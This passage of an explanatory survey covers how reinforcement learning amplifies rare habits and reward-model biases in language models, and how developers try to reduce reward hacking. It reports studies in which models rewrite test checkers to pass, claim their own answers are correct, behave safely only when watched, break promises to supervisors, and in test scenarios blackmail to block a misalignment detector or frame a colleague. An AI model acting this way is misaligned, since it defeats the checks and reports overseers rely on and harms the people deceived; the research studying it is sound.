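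All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. One model professed love for the universe, another sounded like a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own answer as "a complete and well-structured draft" that deserved full marks. The starting model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but some trained models claimed to be Llama 3 or the "Guardian Angel of China". The starting model also denied having feelings every time it was asked, and many of the trained ones claimed to have them. (Many of these would say yes to almost any question, which makes that last change less striking.)

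Claims of feelings may still have been common enough at the start to come up during training. Even 300 denials out of 300 would be consistent with a true claim rate of about 1 per cent, which would produce nearly 400 claims in 38,400 rollouts on similar questions.

The variety across runs resembles the toy models from Geodesic, in which chance decided between equally rewarded actions. But Zhong's reward also changed during each run. The same network produced the answers and the ratings, so an early shift in what the model wrote could also shift what it rated highly. The model was rewarded for naming a valid number, whether high or low, but its ratings could still drift. Runs against a fixed reward model might differ less. Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of its design choices separately, so it shows that such divergence can happen but not how common it is.

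### Features that a model finds easy to detect

When several habits earn the same reward, chance is one of the factors that decide which the model adopts. An early study, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), examined the effect of how easily the starting model can detect the features that trigger a habit.

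Researchers trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews, using a learned sentiment model as the reward. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten. The policy earned reward for a positive continuation if the rating was above six and for a negative one otherwise. The word "review" appeared beside every high rating. The policy could therefore get full reward by using either the number or the word, and only prompts with a high rating or the word, but not both, would reveal which it used.

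Cruz and colleagues measured how easily GPT-2 detects a feature by training a small classifier to recognise it and calculating how many bits were needed to describe the classifier and its errors. Fewer bits meant the feature was easier to detect. When the training prompts contained no counterexamples, policies tended to rely on whichever feature was easier. Counterexamples corrected this, but the proportion needed depended on the task. In the rating task, "review" had to appear without a high rating in 5 per cent of prompts. An easier task needed counterexamples in only 1 per cent of prompts, and a task whose intended feature was a count of spaces needed them in 50 per cent.

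Cruz and colleagues varied the prompts rather than the starting rate of a behaviour, and they used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Still, their finding suggests that two behaviours with the same starting rate and the same bonus may not spread equally, because a policy can more easily learn when to use a behaviour if its cue is easy to detect.

### Cheating on a test that the model can rewrite

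*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic experiment with a verifiable reward. It uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the program that checks the solution in another, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the reward if the check passes, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the check to always pass. The researchers keep the original puzzle, so they can tell exactly when the model has cheated.

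They first trained eight open models with GRPO and no demonstrations. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a problem. The researchers kept every solution that passed the check, as developers often do, which left 15,599 demonstrations. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, involved cheating.

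After fine-tuning, the models' cheating rate was close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to between 80 and 90 per cent during training, and to 96.3 per cent in a final test in which the model always output its most likely token. Qwen3-8B also came to cheat habitually. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B remained below 20 per cent. When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating demonstrations, it hardly cheated, so the small share of bad examples had caused the cheating.

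The published rates don't show whether "nearly zero" means a starting rate of 1 per cent or one in 10,000. Cheating began to spread within about 100 steps, which is 25,600 rollouts at 32 puzzles per step and eight rollouts per puzzle. Even without any growth, a starting rate of 1 per cent would produce about 256 cheating answers in that many rollouts, but a rate of one in 10,000 would produce only two or three. The experiment would be much stronger evidence about rare behaviours if the true rate was closer to one in 10,000.

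The cheat probably spread so quickly because honest work fails on some puzzles. In Geodesic's toy model, a rare exploit took a long time to overtake honest work, but every task there was equally hard. In *Countdown-Code*, a model may never solve some puzzles honestly. If one of eight rollouts cheats on such a puzzle and the other seven fail, GRPO gives the cheating rollout an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, and there is no honest success to reinforce.

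Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating demonstrations directly. They kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with cheating ones until these made up 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The approximate rates of cheating after reinforcement learning were:

| Cheating demonstrations | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
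| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

A larger share made cheating start earlier in all three models. It affected only the speed in the Llama model, but also the final level in the two Qwen models. This partly matches the earlier calculations. A lower starting rate delays a behaviour, and in a run of fixed length, that delay can make the highest level the behaviour would reach look lower than it is.

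The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent after seeing almost 200 cheating demonstrations among 15,599, but reached about 80 per cent after seeing 100 among 2,000. The larger dataset also contained more examples of puzzles solved honestly, so the share of bad examples may not explain the whole difference. Khalifa and colleagues note that, in contrast, a 2025 study of data poisoning by Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of bad examples was enough, whatever the size of the dataset.

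Fine-tuning on demonstrations that include some cheating can even reduce cheating. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on about 60 per cent of puzzles when trained with reinforcement learning alone, but on about 19 per cent when it was first fine-tuned on demonstrations, 5 per cent of which showed cheating. The other 95 per cent had presumably made it better at the puzzle, so it had less to gain from cheating.

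The demonstrations may also have influenced how the models cheated. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct always changed the target to a number it could reach. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the check. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies whichever successful exploit the policy already samples most often.

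### Which starting rates remain untested?

The table summarises these results. It also includes the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, described in the first section, because it has the lowest controlled starting rate.

| Experiment | Starting rate | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Tampering*, keyword tied to quality | 19% | Learned, biased | 100% under PPO and DPO; 60% under best-of-16 |
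| Same, weaker tie to quality | 11% | Learned | 33% under best-of-16 |
| Same, ordinary policies | 10% and 11% | Learned, biased | 21% and 15% under PPO |
| Chen and colleagues | Not reported; rewarded in 1% of examples | Learned, biased | Pattern 8–13% more likely |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not controlled | AI judge with reference answers | Collapse into short openings |
| Zhong | No claims of feelings observed | The policy's own ratings | Different habits in 60 runs |
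| Khalifa and colleagues, 1.2% of demonstrations | Nearly zero | Verifiable | From near zero to 96%, depending on the model |
| Same, 5–20% of demonstrations | Not reported | Verifiable | 19–80% |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | 1 in 232 or fewer in the corpus | Verifiable | 0 of 90 runs learned it; 15 of 20 did at 1 in 232 with longer training |

The lowest nonzero starting rate that researchers measured and then followed through training in these experiments is about 10 per cent for learned rewards and a few in a thousand for verifiable rewards. None of the researchers planted a habit at a rate of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 or one in a million and then trained the model against a reward model with a known bias towards that habit.

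The theories' predictions also differ most in that untested range. With a constant bonus and no KL penalty, lowering the starting rate from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent makes the behaviour take about 750 times longer to reach 50 per cent under the ordinary gradient, but only about four times longer under the natural gradient. Experiments that start at 10 per cent or more can't show which prediction is more accurate for a language model.

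## Does a rewarded habit spread to prompts where it was never rewarded?

A rewarded habit often spreads to prompts where it was never rewarded, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewarding a rare habit in a small part of training can therefore make it more common everywhere. Similarly, penalising a behaviour on some prompts can limit it on prompts where it is rewarded.

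### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

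Both words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select in ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy responses accounted for two-thirds of all goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

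This signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

A shared internal feature would produce this pattern. Suppose creatures appear in one Nerdy answer in 100 and one ordinary answer in 7,800, and training adds 1.6 to the logit for mentioning them on every prompt. The odds then rise about fivefold in both cases, so creatures appear in about one Nerdy answer in 21 and roughly one ordinary answer in 1,560. They are still far more common in Nerdy answers, but the habit has grown by about the same factor in ordinary answers, where it was never rewarded.

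OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to discourage mentions of these creatures.

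The case is good evidence that a learned habit can spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded. It is weaker evidence about how rare a habit can be before training fails to find it, because OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175 per cent could take a word from one response in 100,000 to one in 36,000, or from 1 per cent of responses to 2.75 per cent. The playful prompt also probably made goblins much more common where they were rewarded, as in the earlier example of the otters, so even a tiny overall starting rate would not show that training had found something that rare.

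OpenAI also leaves out the number of rollouts, the share of training prompts that carried the persona, the KL penalty and the size of the bonus. It reports that creature words went with higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, but not how much higher the scores were. Since the signal was supposed to reward playfulness, some of the difference may have come from answers that were also more playful in other ways. A training run without the signal would help to separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

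### Rollouts that become training data

GPT-5.5 could have learned the tic from its predecessors' answers. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic.

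Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much of the fine-tuning data comes from rollouts. Suppose each round of reinforcement learning multiplies a rare habit's rate by five, and a share c of the next model's demonstrations comes from the trained model. The other demonstrations show the habit at its original rate, p0. If fine-tuning reproduces the rate in the demonstrations, a model that started at rate p gives its successor a starting rate of

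p_next = 5c · p + (1 − c) · p0

If rollouts make up 10 per cent of the demonstrations (c = 0.1), the starting rate levels off at 1.8 times p0. If they make up 40 per cent, it reaches 25 times p0 after four rounds and keeps growing until the habit is no longer rare. The tipping point is 20 per cent, where 5c = 1. Developers usually keep the highest-scoring rollouts, which would lower the tipping point if the reward favours the habit.

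A KL penalty gives little protection here because it measures drift from the model each round starts with, and that model already has the habit. The loop can also make a rare behaviour common enough to be sampled. A habit that appears in one response in a million probably won't appear in a run of 100,000 rollouts, but at 25 times that rate it will probably appear two or three times.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference, found that supervised fine-tuning can also transfer exploits from a capable teacher model to its students. In several cases, though, exploits were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from a teacher.

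### When sharing holds a behaviour back

The goblins spread because little in training seems to have discouraged them. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied what happens when some prompts reward a behaviour and others penalise it. They trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. There were 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The automatic checker accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer.

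They varied how many problems had the same wrong answer accepted by the checker. At one extreme, the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each of the 64 problems, and at the other, it accepted the same one for all of them. It made the same number of errors either way.

A simplified version of their argument needs only a few symbols. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain wrong answer, V the share of all its answers that pass, and u the share of problems that accept this wrong answer. Where the checker accepts it, its advantage is 1 − V. Where the checker rejects it, its advantage is −V. If every update carries over fully to every other problem, the average push is

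u · p(1 − V) + (1 − u) · p(−V) = p(u − V)

The wrong answer therefore spreads if the share of problems that accept it is larger than the model's pass rate. If 30 per cent of problems accept it, training amplifies it while the pass rate is 20 per cent and suppresses it once the pass rate reaches 60 per cent. So an improving model can pick up an exploit early in training and lose it later.

In the fuller version, each problem is weighted by how often the model gives the wrong answer to it and how strongly updates on it affect other problems. An exploit that works on few prompts can still spread if the model mostly tries it on those prompts.

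Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of the answers that passed were wrong. The table gives the average change in this share, in percentage points:

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, smaller steps | −10 | +3 |
| Adam, steps three times larger | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10 | +66 |
| Plain gradient descent | about −8 | about +87 |

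Results varied across runs and step sizes. In the ten runs with smaller Adam steps and one shared wrong answer, the final share ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, and the median was slightly lower than at the start. At the two largest Adam step sizes, training amplified the wrong answer even when only one problem accepted it. But at every step size where training converged, cheating ended higher when many problems accepted the same wrong answer than when few did.

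Li and colleagues confirmed that sharing the network was the cause by giving each problem its own copy. The amount of cheating then no longer depended on the number of accepting problems. When they started from a model that gave the wrong answer about equally often on all problems, training suppressed that answer whenever at least some problems rejected it, as the weighting predicts.

Neither effect occurs at the optimum under a KL penalty. All accepted answers to a problem receive the same reward, so the tilt formula does not change the ratio of right to wrong answers among them. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty brought training close to that optimum. The helpful suppression disappeared, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

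Li and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies cheating. A model can exploit a gap in one problem's test suite only on that problem, whereas the cheats in *Countdown-Code* work on every puzzle. They haven't tested this explanation on the language models in those studies. Their own model is very small, its answers are two digits long, and they planted the wrong answers during supervised training.

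The same arithmetic helps to explain the goblins. A wrong answer to a multiplication problem scores below average wherever the checker rejects it, but a goblin in an otherwise good answer may not lower the score. Suppose 5 per cent of prompts carry the Nerdy persona, and a goblin adds one point to the score there and subtracts c points everywhere else. If goblins were equally common on all prompts, a penalty of just over 0.05 points would make them rarer. If they are 78 times as common under the persona, the penalty has to exceed about four points. A reward model that penalised goblins only slightly in ordinary answers would therefore have done little to contain them.

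### A motive that pays in many environments

Some behaviours can earn reward in almost every environment. One example is working out what the grader (whatever scores the answers) will reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of reward-seeking to show why variety in training helps such behaviours.

In each environment, let p be the share of rollouts in which the policy reasons about reward, a their average reward and b the average reward of the other rollouts. The bonus for reward-seeking is a − b, so, as for any single behaviour, the push on its logit is proportional to

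p(1 − p)(a − b)

Reward-seeking grows only while a is larger than b. But training also improves the policy's ordinary skill at the task, which raises b. If reward-seeking is rare, nearly every rollout improves that skill, and b may reach a before p has grown noticeably.

More environments can change the outcome if reward-seeking transfers between them and ordinary skills do not. Suppose b catches up with a after 100 units of training, a − b is 1 until then, and reward-seeking transfers perfectly. With n environments and a starting rate of p0, reward-seeking becomes common after about 1/(n · p0) units. This happens before b catches up if n is larger than 1/(100 · p0). The threshold is 10 environments for a starting rate of one in 1,000, 100 for one in 10,000, and 10,000 for one in a million.

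These numbers come from a simplified version of the model. *Physics of RL* also simulated environments that differ in difficulty and starting rates, with more transfer between similar ones. In several arrangements of these environments, the number needed still grew as the starting rate fell. The simulations assumed that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. If the environments are so alike that ordinary skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, variety gives reward-seeking much less of an advantage.

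The model also treats the two kinds of skill as separate, although a policy that thinks about its grader still has to write working code. If improvements in ordinary skill also raise a, reward-seeking stays ahead for longer and wins more easily. A penalty for tokens used to think about the grader would have the opposite effect, but the model doesn't include one. *Physics of RL* presents the model mainly as a way to identify quantities to measure, and proposes experiments on language models in which researchers could measure or set them.

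### Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward?

A model that seeks reward and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and that OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. The other learned the reverse.

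The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and subtracted the second copy's rate of list comprehensions from the first's. A model that always follows the grader scores 100 points, one that ignores both parties scores 0, and one that always follows the leadership scores −100. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

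They applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often as the run progressed, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents said.

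The grader also affected honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and can't finish its task without that tool. It broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

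Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before the fine-tuning, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either rate alone. That difference grew almost fivefold, but this is only one training run, and the result doesn't show which environments or rewards caused the change.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the preference for the grader on list comprehensions from 33 points to 86. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, adds that a Kimi K2.5 model changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly. At least on short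 Python tasks, the method also identified the favoured authority in models that the researchers had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

These results fit *Physics of RL*, which predicts that varied training favours a general tendency to satisfy graders. They don't test the paper's claim about starting rates, because the tendency was not rare when the training to cheat began. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already sided with the grader by 33 points.

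### From cheating to broader misalignment

In the most extreme case, a habit could spread to behaviour that looks nothing like what training rewarded. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it harmful in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains no examples of harmful behaviour for the model to copy. The paper suggests that training activates a representation of misalignment that the model already has.

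The effect was stronger in "helpful-only" models, which don't get the usual safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* hypothesizes that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. That would make sense if helpful-only models produce misaligned rollouts more often, because training would then have more of them to reward.

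Cheating on tests can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as exiting the program before the tests run. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time.

Jose and Stastny then tested the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never did. The models could not blackmail anyone in the coding problems, so training made this behaviour more common without rewarding it.

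How a model interprets cheating seems to affect how the habit spreads. When Jose and Stastny told the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to. The permission had to be in the prompt, however. They also fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. This model came to approve of cheating and defended that view when challenged, but after reinforcement learning its runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents. A model's stated opinion of a habit is therefore a poor guide to how the habit will spread.

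The wording of the prompt may also help explain why goblins spread more than the patterns that Chen and colleagues planted. Their training prompts included explicit instructions to produce the pattern, whereas the Nerdy prompt included an instruction to be playful but did not mention goblins.

Rewarded habits spread much less in other experiments. Researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied, exploitable coding environments without telling them that the exploits existed. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones similar to their training. But their scores on tests of sabotage, blackmail and similar behaviour hardly changed, even when the researchers described cheating as evil in the training prompt while still rewarding it.

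Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code made both of these models broadly misaligned, so the difference may lie in what they learned from reinforcement learning. A model that finds many different exploits may learn them as separate tricks, whereas one that repeatedly uses one or two known exploits may learn cheating as a general character trait. Hints that describe the exploits could also encourage this general trait by presenting them as a single kind of behaviour. The studies differ in their models, tasks and prompts, so none of these explanations is established. Failed attempts to produce emergent misalignment are also less likely to be published, which would make the effect look more common than it is.

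The results of the four "vulnerability games" in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* fall somewhere between these. Models could earn extra reward by behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, by copying text to satisfy an automatic metric, by changing an exposed score field, or by claiming that their own answers were correct. They often learned these exploits, which transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". Ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores could miss both the exploit and its spread.

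## What reduces the exploitation of reward-model biases?

Several methods reduce the exploitation of reward-model biases, but none has eliminated it. Developers can try to reduce a behaviour's reward bonus Δ or its starting rate p0, or to limit how far training can move the policy. They can also have a judge compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time, or look for new habits while they are still rare. Most of the evidence concerns biases towards common behaviours, such as writing long answers, so the effect on rare behaviours must often be inferred.

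### Preference data that separates a feature from quality

A reward model gives weight to a harmless feature that accompanies good answers, so the most direct remedy is to add comparisons in which the better answer lacks that feature. In the earlier example, answers with the word "notably" won 40 comparisons and lost 16, which gave the word a weight of 0.92. If developers add 24 pairs in which only the worse answer contains the word, wins and losses balance and the weight falls to zero. If they add 64 such pairs instead, the weight becomes −0.69 and the policy learns to avoid the word. Some newer reward models may have acquired their bias against long answers through this kind of overcorrection.

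*RewardExplainer* automates the search for such features. A language model, the explainer, reads two scored answers and proposes features that might explain the difference in score. To test each feature, the method adds it to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. To correct a bias, the method writes the feature into the rejected answers of existing pairs and retrains the reward model on them. This reduced reward hacking on benchmarks and largely preserved general accuracy. But for one reward model, only 48 per cent of the best explainer's proposals and 36 per cent of GPT-4o's passed both checks, so a developer who skipped the checks would often be correcting a bias that didn't exist.

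*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Because neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model learns to give no credit for whatever distinguishes them. Nobody has to name the unwanted features, so the method could cover ones that nobody has thought of, as long as they occur in the answers.

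Removing one bias can cause other problems. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues examined two methods for controlling length. One balanced the training data, and the other gave the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both made scores depend less on length, but they also made the reward model less accurate at predicting human preferences. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which people preferred the longer answer.

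A reward model that has learned to ignore length can still lead to long answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small Gemma model with PPO against ODIN, a reward model that scores length and quality separately, using only the quality score. The answers became four times as long as the starting model's, compared with about twice as long under an ordinary reward model. The result comes from one small model, in a paper that proposes a rival method, but it shows why developers need to check the policy as well as the reward model.

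Developers can remove a known bias more easily if the reward consists of named parts. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a weight for each item in a rubric to preferences from a Gemma model. The weight for sycophancy was positive, even though Gemma had judged the answers under a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. When the researchers penalised sycophancy more heavily, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user said they liked it. This worked for three models and for kinds of text absent from the training data. However, the method works only for behaviours that someone has put in the rubric, and developers would not have thought to include mentions of goblins.

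### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Averaging several reward models reduces the bonuses that arise by luck. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the true quality, a bias that all the models share, and an independent random error. Averaging n models divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n but leaves the shared bias unchanged. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be after optimising the average reward model, which still has biases.

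Of the 1,000 rare behaviours in the earlier estimate, about two dozen had an accidental bonus above one point. Averaging the scores of four reward models with independent errors would halve the standard error and cut the expected number of such behaviours to about 0.03. But the errors are independent only if each model learned from different comparisons. If all four learned from the same 15 comparisons, and a behaviour happened to win ten of them, all four could give it a bonus of about 0.7, which averaging would not reduce.

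Reward models that start from the same language model share its preferences. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members come from separate pre-training runs than when they differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Even then, all the members share some failures.

A developer can also lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the formula

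pessimistic score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty and the average is over the reward models. A very large β gives the ordinary average score, and a very small β gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

If four reward models score a strange answer 4, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 1, but the pessimistic score at β = 0.5 is only 0.14. If all four score it 4, the pessimistic score is 4 for any β. Ensembles therefore fail when their members share a bias, because there is no disagreement to penalise. Pessimism also lowers the scores of good but unusual answers if the reward models disagree about them.

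In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models together judged a policy's answers to school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge.

### Filtering information inside the reward model

An information bottleneck makes the reward model compress each answer into an internal representation before scoring it. Training encourages the representation to predict which answer people prefer and penalises any other information it carries. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call their version InfoRM.

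The researchers trained Llama 2 7B against InfoRM and other reward models, and GPT-4 compared the answers. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM won 58.5 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 13.9 per cent. Against the policy trained with an ensemble that used the lowest score, it won 44.0 per cent and lost 17.7 per cent. The comparison with an ordinary reward model plus a KL penalty was closer. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won 34.9 per cent and lost 28.4 per cent with Llama 2, but won 29.7 per cent and lost 37.8 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B.

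The bottleneck can discard a feature only if the feature doesn't help predict people's choices. In the earlier example, "notably" does help, so the bottleneck can't discard it.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model designed to separate the features that cause quality from those that only accompany it. On mathematics answers, the model's average score hardly varied with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups.

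### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Ordinary samples seldom reveal a reward model's rare errors, but an optimiser can search for them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. They add about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as rejected responses, retrain the target and repeat the attack.

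The attacks worked on three leading reward models. People agreed that the attacking answer was the worse one in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of the tested pairs. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle and the third to answers without punctuation.

After two rounds of retraining, the same attack no longer worked. In tests on real preference data, policies could train for two to three times as many steps before they stopped improving on the starting model. The whole process took about three times as much compute (672 GPU-hours instead of 224). In the synthetic tests, adversarial training raised peak quality only slightly and mainly delayed the decline.

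This method can find errors that an audit of 50 ordinary pairs would almost certainly miss, but it will miss an error that both reward models make. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning from an ordinary starting model, so it may never sample some behaviours that a much longer production run would find.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Developers can also wait until training has made a habit more common and then collect new comparisons. If a habit occurs in one answer in 10,000, 1,000 pairs will contain an average of about 0.2 pairs in which only one answer shows it. Once 10 per cent of answers show the habit, about 180 of 1,000 new pairs will have it in only one answer. The standard error of the habit's weight is then about 0.15, compared with 0.5 for the 15 comparisons in the earlier example. If the developers wait until 99 per cent of answers show the habit, only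 about 20 of 1,000 pairs will be informative.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round. Keeping all the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

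Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable, but it discarded what the policy had learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

### What does a lower starting rate buy?

Developers can lower p0 by filtering a habit out of the fine-tuning data or by starting from a different model. The earlier formulas show how much time a tenfold cut buys, assuming a bonus of 1 and no KL penalty:

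| Update rule | Time to one half from 1% | Time to one half from 0.1% | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 |
| GRPO, very large groups, no other variation in reward | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Natural gradient | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 |

With a KL penalty of coefficient β, an additional reward bonus of 2.3β offsets a tenfold cut in a behaviour's starting rate at the optimum. At β = 0.1, that is 0.23 points. If the behaviour's total bonus is 12β, lowering its starting rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 lowers its final rate only from 94 to 62 per cent.

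Lowering a behaviour's starting rate therefore delays the habit, but training still rewards it. A longer run, or a second run that starts from the first one's policy, may still make it common. Lowering the rate is most useful when it makes the behaviour too rare to sample. In 100,000 rollouts, a behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and one with a rate of one in a million has a 10 per cent chance.

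Filtering out the cheating demonstrations worked well in *Countdown-Code*, but removing the visible examples isn't always enough. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* cites two studies, *Subliminal Learning* and *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which models still learned a trait from data that researchers had filtered to exclude it.

A developer can also start from an earlier model. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert discusses assistants that refuse harmless requests and says the base model is often the best starting point for changing such behaviour, because models that have had a lot of post-training are harder to change. However, the developer then has to repeat the rest of the post-training.

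### Early stopping and bounded rewards

Early stopping ends training before the answers get worse. It works if the developer can measure quality independently of the reward model, but a harmless-looking habit may spread while quality is still improving.

Reward shaping transforms the score before training uses it. Fu and colleagues compare each rollout's score r with the score r_ref of an answer from the starting model, and use

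shaped reward = σ(r − r_ref)

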